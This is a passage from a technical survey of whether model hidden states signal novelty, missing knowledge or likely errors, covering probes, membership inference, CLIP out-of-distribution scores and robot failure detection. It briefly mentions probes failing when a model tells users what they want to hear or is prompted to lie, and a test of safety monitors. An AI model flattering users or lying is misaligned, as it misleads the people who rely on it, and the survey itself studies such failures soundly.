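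In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how models answer questions that have no available answer. They looked at the model's scores for the first token of its reply, and compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring token that would begin an admission of ignorance. Across ten models, the difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured an answer for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the earlier layers built up a preference for answering, which parts of the later layers counteracted, often too weakly to reverse it.

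Recent models still falsely recognise unfamiliar names. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of made-up names as belonging to a specific person. This evidence comes from the models' answers, not their hidden states, so we can't tell whether they lacked an internal signal of unfamiliarity or had one that didn't affect their answers.

### Whether hidden states mark texts from training

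Names are a small part of most inputs, but hidden states might also show whether a whole text was in a model's training data. The task of detecting this is called *membership inference*. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained linear probes for this task at every layer. On Qwen2-7B, the best layer's probe distinguished texts from before a cutoff date (members) from later ones (non-members) with an AUROC of 0.78. On Tulu 3, whose fine-tuning collection is public, late-layer probes distinguished examples in two parts of that collection from held-out examples with AUROCs of only 0.553 for one part and 0.605 for the other.

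Dai and colleagues used two controls: the usual check with scrambled labels and a text-only baseline. The baseline predicts membership from word frequencies and other surface statistics, without running the model. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may have learned only surface differences between the two sets of texts.

The probe clearly beat the text-only baseline on the dated texts, but it may still have relied on their dates. A language model represents the people and events in a text much better than word counts do, so a probe on its hidden states could detect that a text is recent when the baseline cannot. Dates could not separate the held-out examples from Tulu 3, and there the signal was weak. The model and the stage of training also differed, so dates may not explain the whole drop. A probe that detects recent events is somewhat useful for detecting novelty, but it does not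 show that the model's internal states record each text it has read.

A weak membership probe leaves open whether training left information in the hidden states that the probe did not extract. Dai and colleagues therefore measured how well three predictors could guess the next token of a text at each layer. One uses only the overall frequency of each token. The second is a linear probe trained on the hidden state, and the third applies the model's own final output step to the hidden state at that layer. With L for a predictor's average loss, the scores are

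D = L(frequency) − L(probe)

U = L(frequency) − L(output step)

G = D − U = L(output step) − L(probe)

D measures the information a probe can decode, U measures the information the model's output step can read, and G is the *readout gap* between them. If the three losses are 6, 3.5 and 5, then D is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, U is 6 − 5 = 1, and G is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. U is an imperfect measure of use because early hidden states are not yet in the form the output step requires. Dai and colleagues therefore compared how training changed the scores of members and non-members.

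Ordinary fine-tuning on a text raised both D and U more for members than for non-members. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reconstructing texts instead lowered U for both groups. The drop was smaller for members, which left a difference of 0.18 to 0.20 units at the final layer on two sets of competition mathematics problems. D showed no comparable difference. Training can therefore change how readily a model expresses what it has learned about a text without changing how much a probe can decode.

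Some training leaves hardly any trace in these measures. Dai and colleagues added 64 mathematics problems to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Afterwards, the model's loss on the written solutions separated those problems from unused ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.494, compared with 0.491 before. Two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems gave an AUROC of 0.908. Yet the reinforcement learning did affect the model's accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the practised problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. A detector based on this loss would therefore classify practised problems as new.

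### Frequency and linear structure

Pretraining leaves a clearer trace in the way models represent common facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They tested whether a single linear map could replace the model's computation for a whole relation:

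o ≈ W · s + b

Here, s is the hidden state of the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model produces the object ("trumpet"). They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. To test the map, they used it to edit the subject's hidden state so that the model would name another musician's instrument, and counted how often this worked.

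The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the pretraining data. Success was above 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Early versions of the OLMo models also did well if they had already passed the threshold, so the number of exposures mattered more than the stage of training.

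A model may know a fact even when there is no linear map for it. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, although edits made using a linear map worked for only 44% of stars. The stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also predicted how often a term occurred in the pretraining data from how well the linear map worked. For relations they had not used to fit the predictor, about 70% of its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten of the true count. Estimates based only on the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer were barely better than guessing the average. The method also transferred between models, so it might help researchers study pretraining data that developers keep secret.

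However, individual estimates are too unreliable to judge a single input. For example, "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. The method also requires the correct answer in advance, which is rarely available for an unfamiliar input.

### Familiar things in a new arrangement

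All of these signals concern names, facts or particular texts. The entity latents can respond to some new combinations of ordinary words, such as "turquoise" and "submarine". But the model can learn a song title as a unit, so changing a word makes the title unfamiliar. Most situations have no such fixed wording.

The failed function call that Feng and colleagues used to test safety monitors, for example, contains no unfamiliar name that an entity latent could detect. Even a perfect detector of training-data membership would not help, because it would flag almost every long conversation as new. The default refusal circuit could make matters worse, because familiar names in a strange situation would activate the features that suppress "can't answer".

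These failures are predictions based on how the signals work. Researchers could test them by taking people and places that a model knows well, describing them in relations that never occur in an open pretraining dataset, and checking whether any latent separates these descriptions from equally plausible ones that do occur.

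## Internal signals of confidence and missing knowledge

Entity latents respond only to names. A confidence signal would apply more widely, because the model has some chance of correctly answering any question that has a right answer. Researchers train probes to estimate this chance from hidden states. If a question is too unfamiliar for the model to answer, a good probe should give a low estimate. But a probe learns from answers that have already been graded, so its estimates may be wrong for a new kind of question.

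### Building a confidence probe

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a simple probe in four steps:

1. They gave a model thousands of trivia questions and saved the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything.
2. They let the model answer and compared each answer with a reference answer.
3. They computed the mean hidden state of the questions that the model got right, μ₊, and of those it got wrong, μ₋.
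4. They scored new questions by their position along the line from μ₋ to μ₊.

With w = μ₊ − μ₋ and μ for the midpoint between the two means, the score is

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Other probes read the hidden state after the answer, so they can judge that particular answer as well as the question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trains separate probes for the moments before and after a solution. Each is a logistic classifier,

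p(correct | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. With w = (2, 0) and b = −2, the hidden state (1.5, 0) gives σ(1) = 0.73, and (0.5, 0) gives σ(−1) = 0.27.

Such probes need few examples; Cencerrado and colleagues got solid results from 160 graded questions. But the grades have to be right. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that on a set of science questions, grades based on shared words agreed with a human grader only 55% of the time, compared with 94% for grades from another language model. Probes trained on the language model's grades were also more accurate.

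### From P(IK) to semantic entropy probes

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The target is the fraction of sampled answers that are right, so if 12 of 20 are right, P(IK) should be 0.6. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports in its review of earlier work that the predictions got worse on kinds of question left out of the training but remained useful.

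A year later, Azaria and Mitchell introduced truth probes. They ran a model on statements labelled true or false and trained a small neural network, SAPLMA, to predict the labels from the model's hidden states. After training on several subjects, SAPLMA could also judge statements about a subject it had not seen. But Azizian and colleagues cite a later test in which such probes lost roughly 20% of their accuracy on statements with a simple negation, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". This suggests that the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

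Both methods need someone to decide which answers or statements are true. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues avoided this by training probes to predict *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. To compute it, one samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and takes the entropy over the groups. With p(m) for the share of answers that have meaning m,

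H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m)

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If all ten answers named Canberra, each worded differently, the entropy over wordings would be ln 10 = 2.30, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

A semantic entropy probe estimates semantic entropy from a single hidden state, without sampling multiple answers. However, even a perfect estimate would miss consistent errors, because a model that wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of 0. When *PARALLAX* (2026) re-tested methods for detecting false answers, semantic entropy probes were near chance on every collection of texts, while SAPLMA beat chance on two of them.

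### Why confidence is not novelty

A model can be confident or unsure about both familiar and novel questions, as the table shows.

| | The model should be confident | The model should be unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Answerable: "What is the capital of France?" | Ambiguous: "What is the population of Georgia?" (the country or the US state) |
| **Novel** | Answerable by general skill: "A glimp has three more legs than a horse. How many legs does it have?" | Beyond the model: "Who won the final?", about a match played after training ended |

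A confidence probe separates the columns, but a novelty detector has to separate the rows. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of all four kinds of question, and a perfect confidence probe gives high confidence to the left column and low confidence to the right. Half of the novel questions and half of the familiar ones then get high confidence, so the probe has an AUROC of 0.5 as a novelty detector.

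Splitting the right-hand column would help. The ambiguous question involves aleatoric uncertainty, and the question about the match involves epistemic uncertainty. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) link false answers mainly to epistemic uncertainty. A probe for epistemic uncertainty would no longer raise false alarms on ambiguous questions, but it would still flag familiar facts that the model has failed to learn, and it would miss the glimp.

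### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

Ordinary text has no labels for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) used a larger model to supply them. They looked at points where a small model was uncertain about the next token. If the larger model was confident there, they treated the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, since the answer was evidently knowable. If the larger model was also uncertain, they treated the small model's uncertainty as mostly aleatoric. For example, a larger model might confidently predict the town where a novelist was born, but no model can reliably predict what a character will find behind a door.

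Linear probes trained on the small model's hidden states accurately predicted whether the model had a gap in its own knowledge or the context had many possible continuations. Probes trained on one type of text also worked on others. This suggests that the hidden states distinguish the two cases.

However, the labels are seriously flawed for detecting novelty. If a subject is new to both models, both will be uncertain, and the method will label the uncertainty as aleatoric. The probe therefore learns to recognise facts that a bigger model trained on similar data would have learned. Subjects new to both models are either absent from the probe's training data or mislabelled.

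### Feature gaps

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from a definition of epistemic uncertainty that needs no second model. Let P be the model's probabilities for the next token and P* those of an ideal model that lacks no knowledge or ability. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two parts:

−Σ P* ln P = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

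The entropy H(P*) is the aleatoric part, because even the ideal model can't remove it. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from P*. Suppose there are two possible tokens. The ideal model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the actual model gives each 0.5. The total is 0.693, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic.

Nobody has the ideal model, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it by the same model with the best possible instructions placed before the input. The two then share all their weights, including the output matrix W, and differ only in their hidden states. With h for the actual model's last hidden state and h* for the ideal one's,

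KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ 2 · ‖W‖ · ‖h* − h‖

The proof splits the divergence into a sum of two terms. The first is the average difference between the two models' raw token scores, and the second is the difference between the constants that turn those scores into probabilities. Neither term can exceed the length of W(h* − h), which is at most ‖W‖ · ‖h* − h‖.

The bound can be loose. In the example, if the hidden state is a single number and the output weights are 0.5 and −0.5, the actual model has h = 0 and the ideal one has h* = 2.197. The bound is then 3.11, more than eight times the true divergence of 0.368. Epistemic uncertainty must be low when the hidden state is close to the ideal one, but it can also be low when the two are far apart, because they may differ in directions that hardly affect the next token.

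Since h* is unknown, Bakman and colleagues guessed which features make up most of the gap. They studied questions about a supplied document and chose three features: whether the model relies on the document, whether it has understood it, and whether it is being honest. To find the direction for honesty, they ran each example twice, once telling the model to be honest and once telling it to lie, and took the main direction of the differences. They found the other two directions in a similar way. The final score is a weighted sum of an answer's positions along the three directions, with the weights fitted to 256 graded answers.

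In practice, the method is a correctness probe that can use only three directions. The bound motivates this design, but the weights are learned from graded answers. This restriction often helped. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.780 on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, compared with 0.728 for SAPLMA trained on the same number of examples. On questions about research papers, the two were nearly level, at 0.753 and 0.747. When Bakman and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, their method also performed better than SAPLMA.

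The uncertainty score did worst with Mistral 7B on questions about long stories, where it reached 0.651 and SAPLMA reached 0.713. Bakman and colleagues note that 13.3% of these inputs exceeded the model's 32,000-token limit, and suspect that the three features become unreliable outside the range of lengths the model was trained on. If so, the score failed because the input was novel to the model.

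The choice of ideal model also limits what the score can measure. One fixed set of instructions can make a model read a document more carefully, but it can't supply the missing fact for every question. The method is therefore better suited to detecting when a model fails to use available information than when it lacks knowledge.

### Why a probe may fail on new inputs

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it can be confidently wrong, like the image classifiers that label a dog as a truck. Suppose the logistic probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −2 was trained only on questions where the second number of the hidden state lay between −1 and 1. A new question with the hidden state (1.5, 40) is far outside that range, but the second weight is 0, so the probe outputs 0.73, the same as for (1.5, 0). For (4, 40), it outputs a probability of σ(6) = 0.998 that the model will answer correctly, although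 its training data included no questions of this kind.

A direction can also mean something different on new inputs. In trivia, the probe may have learned to detect whether the model recognises a name, which is a good predictor of whether it can recall a fact about that person. In a word problem about a shopkeeper called Maria, the same direction may not predict whether the model will get the sum right. Adding more trivia questions would not correct this. When Cencerrado and colleagues did so, the probe's results on word problems stayed near chance.

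Researchers usually test for these failures by training a probe on one dataset and applying it to another. The second dataset is new to the probe but rarely to the language model, whose pretraining covered trivia, arithmetic and much else. Such tests are easier in one respect than tests on truly novel inputs, because the language model processes the data normally.

### Tests on new questions and tasks

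The evidence for transfer comes mostly from factual questions. Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probe on trivia and compared it with the probed model's stated confidence and with a classifier that used only the text of the question, processed by a separate model. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether Llama 3.3 70B would answer correctly.

| Test questions | Probe | Text of the question | Stated confidence |
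|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same dataset) | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The text-based classifier lost much of its accuracy on new datasets, while the probe kept most of its accuracy on nearly all of them. The hidden states therefore contain information about what this particular model can answer that is not in the wording. The probe failed on word problems, but probably not because they involve numbers, since it did well on simple arithmetic. A word problem takes several steps, and before the model has written any of them, its hidden state may contain little information about whether it will get them right.

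Some of the tested models occasionally replied "I don't know". The questions that prompted this reply had the lowest probe scores, lower than those of questions answered wrongly. The probe's direction therefore correlates with abstaining, but this doesn't show that it causes the models to abstain.

In most other tests, probes also work on new datasets of a similar kind but not on new kinds of task. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports reasonable transfer between datasets within one domain, such as mathematics, but no consistent transfer from factual questions to mathematics. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven tasks with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions, but those for biology questions and for mathematics mostly worked only on their own kind of task.

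Azizian and colleagues attribute this to the angles between the probes' weight vectors. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with more similar weights transferred better (correlation 0.59). The word "orthogonal" in their title is too strong, because a similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60°, and two random directions in a hidden state of 3,584 numbers would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Two probes with low similarity can also detect the same thing, as the nearly perpendicular detectors of invented entities in Gemma 2 2B showed. The failed transfers are better evidence that the probes detect different things than the angles are.

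Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on that task. A more complex probe that could apply different rules to different inputs did no better. They also tried stricter thresholds, meant to accept at most 30% of wrong answers as right. An ordinary probe accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but far more on some tasks. The most cautious method cut this to 9%, but it also cut the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

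*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that both simple probes and leading detectors were close to random outside their training data, even when transferred between similar question-answering tasks. In *PARALLAX*, every method scored about 0.50 on legal texts.

A probe's inputs affect how well it transfers. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of internal measurement on seven datasets of short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice questions. With Qwen3-8B, a probe on the last hidden state had an AUROC of 0.792 on a new dataset of the same format but only 0.603 on a new format. For a probe on attention patterns, the AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.547. For a probe that used only three numbers, it barely changed, from 0.760 to 0.746. Two of the numbers measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and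 the third is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. A probe with so few inputs has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one format.

A harder test suggests that such probes learn little beyond this entropy. Srey and colleagues trained probes on all seven datasets together, then used them to judge individual claims in longer texts about books, cities, films and other subjects. The table gives the average AUROC over eight subject areas.

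| Score | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Probe on the three numbers | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Entropy alone, without training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |

The three-number probe was no better than entropy, which needs neither graded answers nor access to hidden states. But entropy is not always reliable. In *PARALLAX*, the probabilities of the tokens in an answer barely distinguished false answers from correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 on questions about common misconceptions.

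*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari et al., 2026) attributes probes' poor transfer partly to shortcuts. In trivia, for example, short answers may be right more often, so a probe can learn to detect length instead of correctness. To prevent this, Bhandari et al. added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the word alone could reveal the label.

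The new probes, trained on trivia and tested on two other sets of questions with three small models, beat ordinary probes in five of the six tests. The largest gains were in Gemma 2 2B, where the AUROC rose from 0.654 to 0.745 on one set and from 0.541 to 0.653 on the other, PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

However, the balancing removes less than Bhandari and colleagues assume, because a probe can still use answer length by combining it with the added word. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 30% of long ones. A probe that predicts the added word is accurate whenever a short answer comes with "True" or a long one with "False" will be right 70% of the time. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. The better transfer is real, but its cause is uncertain.

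The same design may explain why two studies disagree about how complex a probe should be. Bhandari and colleagues found that small neural networks usually transferred better than linear probes, while Srey and colleagues found that more complex probes generally transferred worse. In the first study, the label depends on the combination of the answer's correctness and the added word, which a linear probe can't read unless the language model has already computed it.

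Bhandari and colleagues also reduced Gemma's hidden states from 2,304 dimensions to the 64 along which they varied most on trivia, and retrained the probe. The probe kept 95% of its advantage over chance on the easier of the two new sets, but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 dimensions, its advantage on PopQA was no longer statistically detectable. Some of the information that helps with obscure subjects therefore lies in directions along which the hidden states vary little across ordinary questions, and a probe trained on those questions has little data for learning to use it.

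Probes transfer more easily between models than between tasks. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained to detect invented details in one model's text typically lost only 0.02–0.04 in AUROC on text from other models. This is useful for monitoring, but it suggests that the probes detect properties of the text more than the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

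Truth probes show a similar pattern. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B also worked on the other four. The probes did poorly when the model told users what they wanted to hear, and when the prompt asked it to play a dishonest person. In the second case, the user expects a false statement, so a probe that had partly learned to detect unexpected statements would misclassify it.

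Azizian and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that most tasks formed separate clusters, with tasks more clearly separated than right and wrong answers. A distance score might therefore serve as a safeguard by detecting questions from a new task, on which the confidence probe fails. The score would measure distance from the probe's own training questions, which are fully known. Azizian and colleagues did not test this, and the score would probably also reject some new questions on which the probe works well.

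### Errors that leave no internal trace

Some errors may be undetectable from hidden states, however good the probe. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), Ashok and May trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of a prompt to predict what Llama 3.1 8B would do next. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence was high enough for about 90% accuracy on separate test examples.

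The probes worked for many kinds of behaviour. They could often predict the answer the model would choose once it had written out its reasoning. When Ashok and May used these predictions in place of the reasoning on 27 datasets, they cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. The probes also predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They made confident predictions for 15% of the questions in one dataset, 44% in another and 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, and more than 90% of these predictions were right.

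But Ashok and May got close to random results when they trained probes to predict whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong. They suggest that a probe can't detect a property that the model itself could identify only with outside knowledge. Cencerrado and colleagues did predict errors on trivia, so the limit is not absolute. The type of question may explain part of the difference, because a model can pick the right option by luck, which is why Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions. In trivia, the model's ignorance may also be easier to detect, for instance when it doesn't recognise a name, whereas a misconception learned as fact gives no such sign.

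Internal signals cannot reveal every kind of novelty. Suppose a country moves its capital after a model's training has ended, and a user asks for the capital in the same words as before the move. The weights and the prompt are unchanged, so every hidden state is the same, and no probe or distance score computed from those states can show that the answer is now wrong. To detect this kind of novelty, the system needs new information, such as a recent news article in the prompt.

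## Vision, video and robot models

Vision and robot models have a better chance than language models of registering a new situation in their hidden states, because a camera can pass on changes in the world, while a language model receives only its prompt. But most scenes that differ from the training data contain familiar objects in a new place or under new light, and a detector that flags all of them may be reacting only to appearance.

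### Matching an image with a list of names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for captions. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-caption pairs to give each image and its caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. This method picks a class even if none fits.

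Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a way to catch such images, called *maximum concept matching*. Let sᵢ be the cosine similarity between the image vector and the caption vector of class i, and τ a constant that they usually set to 1. The score is

MCM = maxᵢ [ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

The MCM score is high when an image matches one class much better than the rest and low when it matches all of them about equally. Suppose the listed classes are dog, cat and horse. A blurry photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16, and a photograph of a wolf has 0.27, 0.25 and 0.24. The dog's MCM score is 0.356 and the wolf's is 0.339, close to the 0.333 of an even match, so a threshold between the two scores flags only the wolf. The highest similarity alone would make the wolf look more familiar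 than the dog.

With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as the list, MCM separated images of listed classes from images of unlisted ones with an average AUROC of 0.908 across four collections of novel photographs. The highest similarity alone reached 0.836, and Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same model's image vectors without captions, reached 0.731. MCM needs no training images or examples of novelty, so a user can change the task by changing the list.

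### Unlisted objects and new objects

That flexibility makes the result ambiguous. If the user adds "wolf" to the list, the wolf photograph no longer counts as novel, although its image vector is unchanged. CLIP's pretraining data surely included many images of wolves. A low MCM score shows that an image fits none of the listed names well, which is useful for a classifier but is weak evidence that the training data lacked similar images.

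Ming and colleagues explicitly define novelty by the list of names, not by the pretraining data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) treats this as a different task from ordinary novelty detection. MCM could also classify something new as familiar, such as a vehicle invented after pretraining that matches "truck" much better than any other name on the list.

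Pretraining may also make the test easier. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that the source of a CLIP model's training data affected its MCM results more than the amount did. Among models trained on the same source, those that classified the listed objects more accurately were also better at detecting unlisted ones. Both findings suggest that MCM depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) therefore recommends replacing everyday objects in these tests with specialised images, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs.

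### Distances for images the model hardly knows

In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) ran a test of this kind on three frozen models, CLIP and its newer relatives SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2. The familiar images came from breast tumours and belonged to three classes: dividing cells, cells that resemble them, and background tissue. The models matched these images with the right class names only 22–32% of the time, no better than guessing among three equally common classes, so captions were of little use here.

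Bolluyt and Comaniciu used labelled images instead of class names. They computed the mean image vector of each class and one covariance matrix for the variation around the means, then assigned each new image to the class with the nearest mean. Accuracy rose to 81–84%, so the image vectors contained distinctions that were lost when classifying by name.

The distance to the nearest mean also serves as the novelty score. ReMaD changes the usual Mahalanobis distance by leaving out the directions in which the familiar images vary least. If vⱼ is the j-th direction in order of variance and λⱼ its variance, the score is

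d²(x) = min over c of Σⱼ (vⱼ · (x − μ_c))² / λⱼ, summed over the first k directions only

Dividing by a tiny variance can turn noise into a large distance. For example, a deviation of 0.05 in a direction with variance 0.0001 adds 25 to the sum. ReMaD keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variance is spread over many directions. Making this choice requires only familiar images.

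The table gives the AUROC of ReMaD on near and far novelty, for the tumour images and for ImageNet-1K.

| Model | Tumours, near | Tumours, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.887 | 1.000 | 0.658 | 0.825 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.818 | 0.996 | 0.736 | 0.905 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.906 |

Most of ReMaD's performance comes from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Leaving out directions raised the AUROC by about 0.01 or less on the near tumour images, and by 0.05 to 0.08 on far images with ImageNet-1K. Across all four familiar collections, ReMaD beat both ordinary Mahalanobis distance and straight-line distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The method assumes that directions with little variance contain mostly noise. This assumption worked here, but Bhandari and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B such directions held some of the information a confidence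 probe needed for obscure subjects.

The tumour results show that a model can detect a difference between images of an unfamiliar kind, but not that it detected new content. The near images came from other parts of the same collection, which was assembled for finding dividing cells. They probably show the same kinds of cell in other tissue or from other sources, so the distance may reflect differences in staining or image quality. New kinds of everyday object, which were probably in the models' pretraining data, were harder to detect. Evidently, pretraining on an object doesn't ensure that its vector lies far from those of similar objects.

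### What earlier layers add

All of these scores use the last layer, where some new objects remained hard to separate from familiar ones even in the largest DINOv2 model. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) looked for further signals in earlier layers. They did this without any training, by passing the vector from each layer through CLIP's final projection, which makes it comparable with the caption vectors, and computing an MCM score for every layer.

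Single earlier layers rarely did better than the last one. Averaging the last layer's score with those of a few earlier layers worked better, because the layers made different mistakes. But the best layers to combine varied by dataset. Only four of the 50 best combinations for ImageNet-1K were also among the 50 best for Pascal VOC, a smaller collection of everyday photographs.

To choose layers without examples of novelty, Meza De la Jara and colleagues used unlabelled familiar images:

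1. They listed possible combinations of up to five layers, always including the last.
2. For each combination, they computed the average MCM score of every familiar image.
3. They sorted the scores into bins and computed the entropy of the shares of images in the bins.
4. They kept the combination with the lowest entropy.

If one combination puts 80% of the familiar images in one bin and 20% in another, its entropy is 0.50. If another spreads them evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39, so the method selects the first. The rationale is that novel images are easier to detect when the familiar scores are tightly grouped. But a score that gave every image the same value would have an entropy of zero and be useless. The criterion therefore works only if the combinations with low entropy also happen to detect novel images well. They did in the tests on CLIP, but a user with only familiar images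 can't check this.

The table shows the percentage of novel images wrongly classified as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. The results are for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized CLIP model, with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data.

| Novel images | Last layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 30.7% | 16.0% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% |
| Places (scenes) | 43.7% | 35.7% |
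| SUN (scenes) | 37.4% | 45.6% |
| Average | 42.3% | 30.7% |

The improvement was largest for Textures, while results on SUN got worse. In this model, colours and textures are most prominent in layers 2 to 5 and objects in layers 9 to 12, so part of the gain probably reflects differences in appearance. But the method also raised the average AUROC from 0.681 to 0.757 on NINCO and SSB-Hard, two collections of new objects that closely resemble the listed ones. This suggests that the earlier layers also contributed some information about content. The method still accepted 75% of these novel images as familiar.

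The benefit depended on the model. It was greatest in the smaller CLIP models, whose layers hold varied information but tend to predict the same class. In a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, the average share of novel images that passed fell only from 37.2% to 37.1%. Vision transformers trained on labelled images also gained little, because their early layers gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 improved less reliably than CLIP. The earlier layers of a large model therefore do not always contain a usable signal that the last layer lacks.

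### A distance score for robot arms

A *vision-language-action model* controls a robot. It receives camera images, the position of the robot's arm and an instruction such as "Put all red blocks in the top drawer", and it produces a sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few, then the model receives new images and produces a new sequence. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) adapted the Mahalanobis distance to two such models, π0.5 with 3.6 billion parameters and X-VLA with 0.9 billion.

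Both models start from random noise and refine it into movements over several steps. The noise also affects the hidden states, which would therefore differ between two runs on the same scene. The method removes this variation as follows:

1. Draw one sample of noise and use it for every input from then on.
2. Run the model on the demonstrations used for fine-tuning (100 per task in the real-world tests). Save the last-layer hidden state at each token position after the first refinement step. Each position corresponds to one future movement.
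3. Compute a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position.
4. While the robot works, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance at every position and use the largest as the score.

Taking the largest distance, rather than the average, keeps the other positions from masking one unusual position. If 29 positions have a squared distance of 1,000 and one has 5,000, the average is only 1,133. On a task in a toy kitchen, using separate statistics for each position instead of one mean and covariance for all positions raised X-VLA's result from 0.67 to 1.00 on the measure used below.

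VLA-FAIL combines this distance with a second detector, *action consistency*, which compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out. Its score rises if the two repeatedly differ. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either detector crosses its threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted the robot's failures on six real tasks and a large set of simulated ones. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve. A random score would get an area equal to the failure rate, so the table includes that rate. The figures are averages over tasks for the real tasks and over groups of tasks for the simulation.

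| Model and setting | Failure rate | Distance | Action consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, real robot | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, real robot | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
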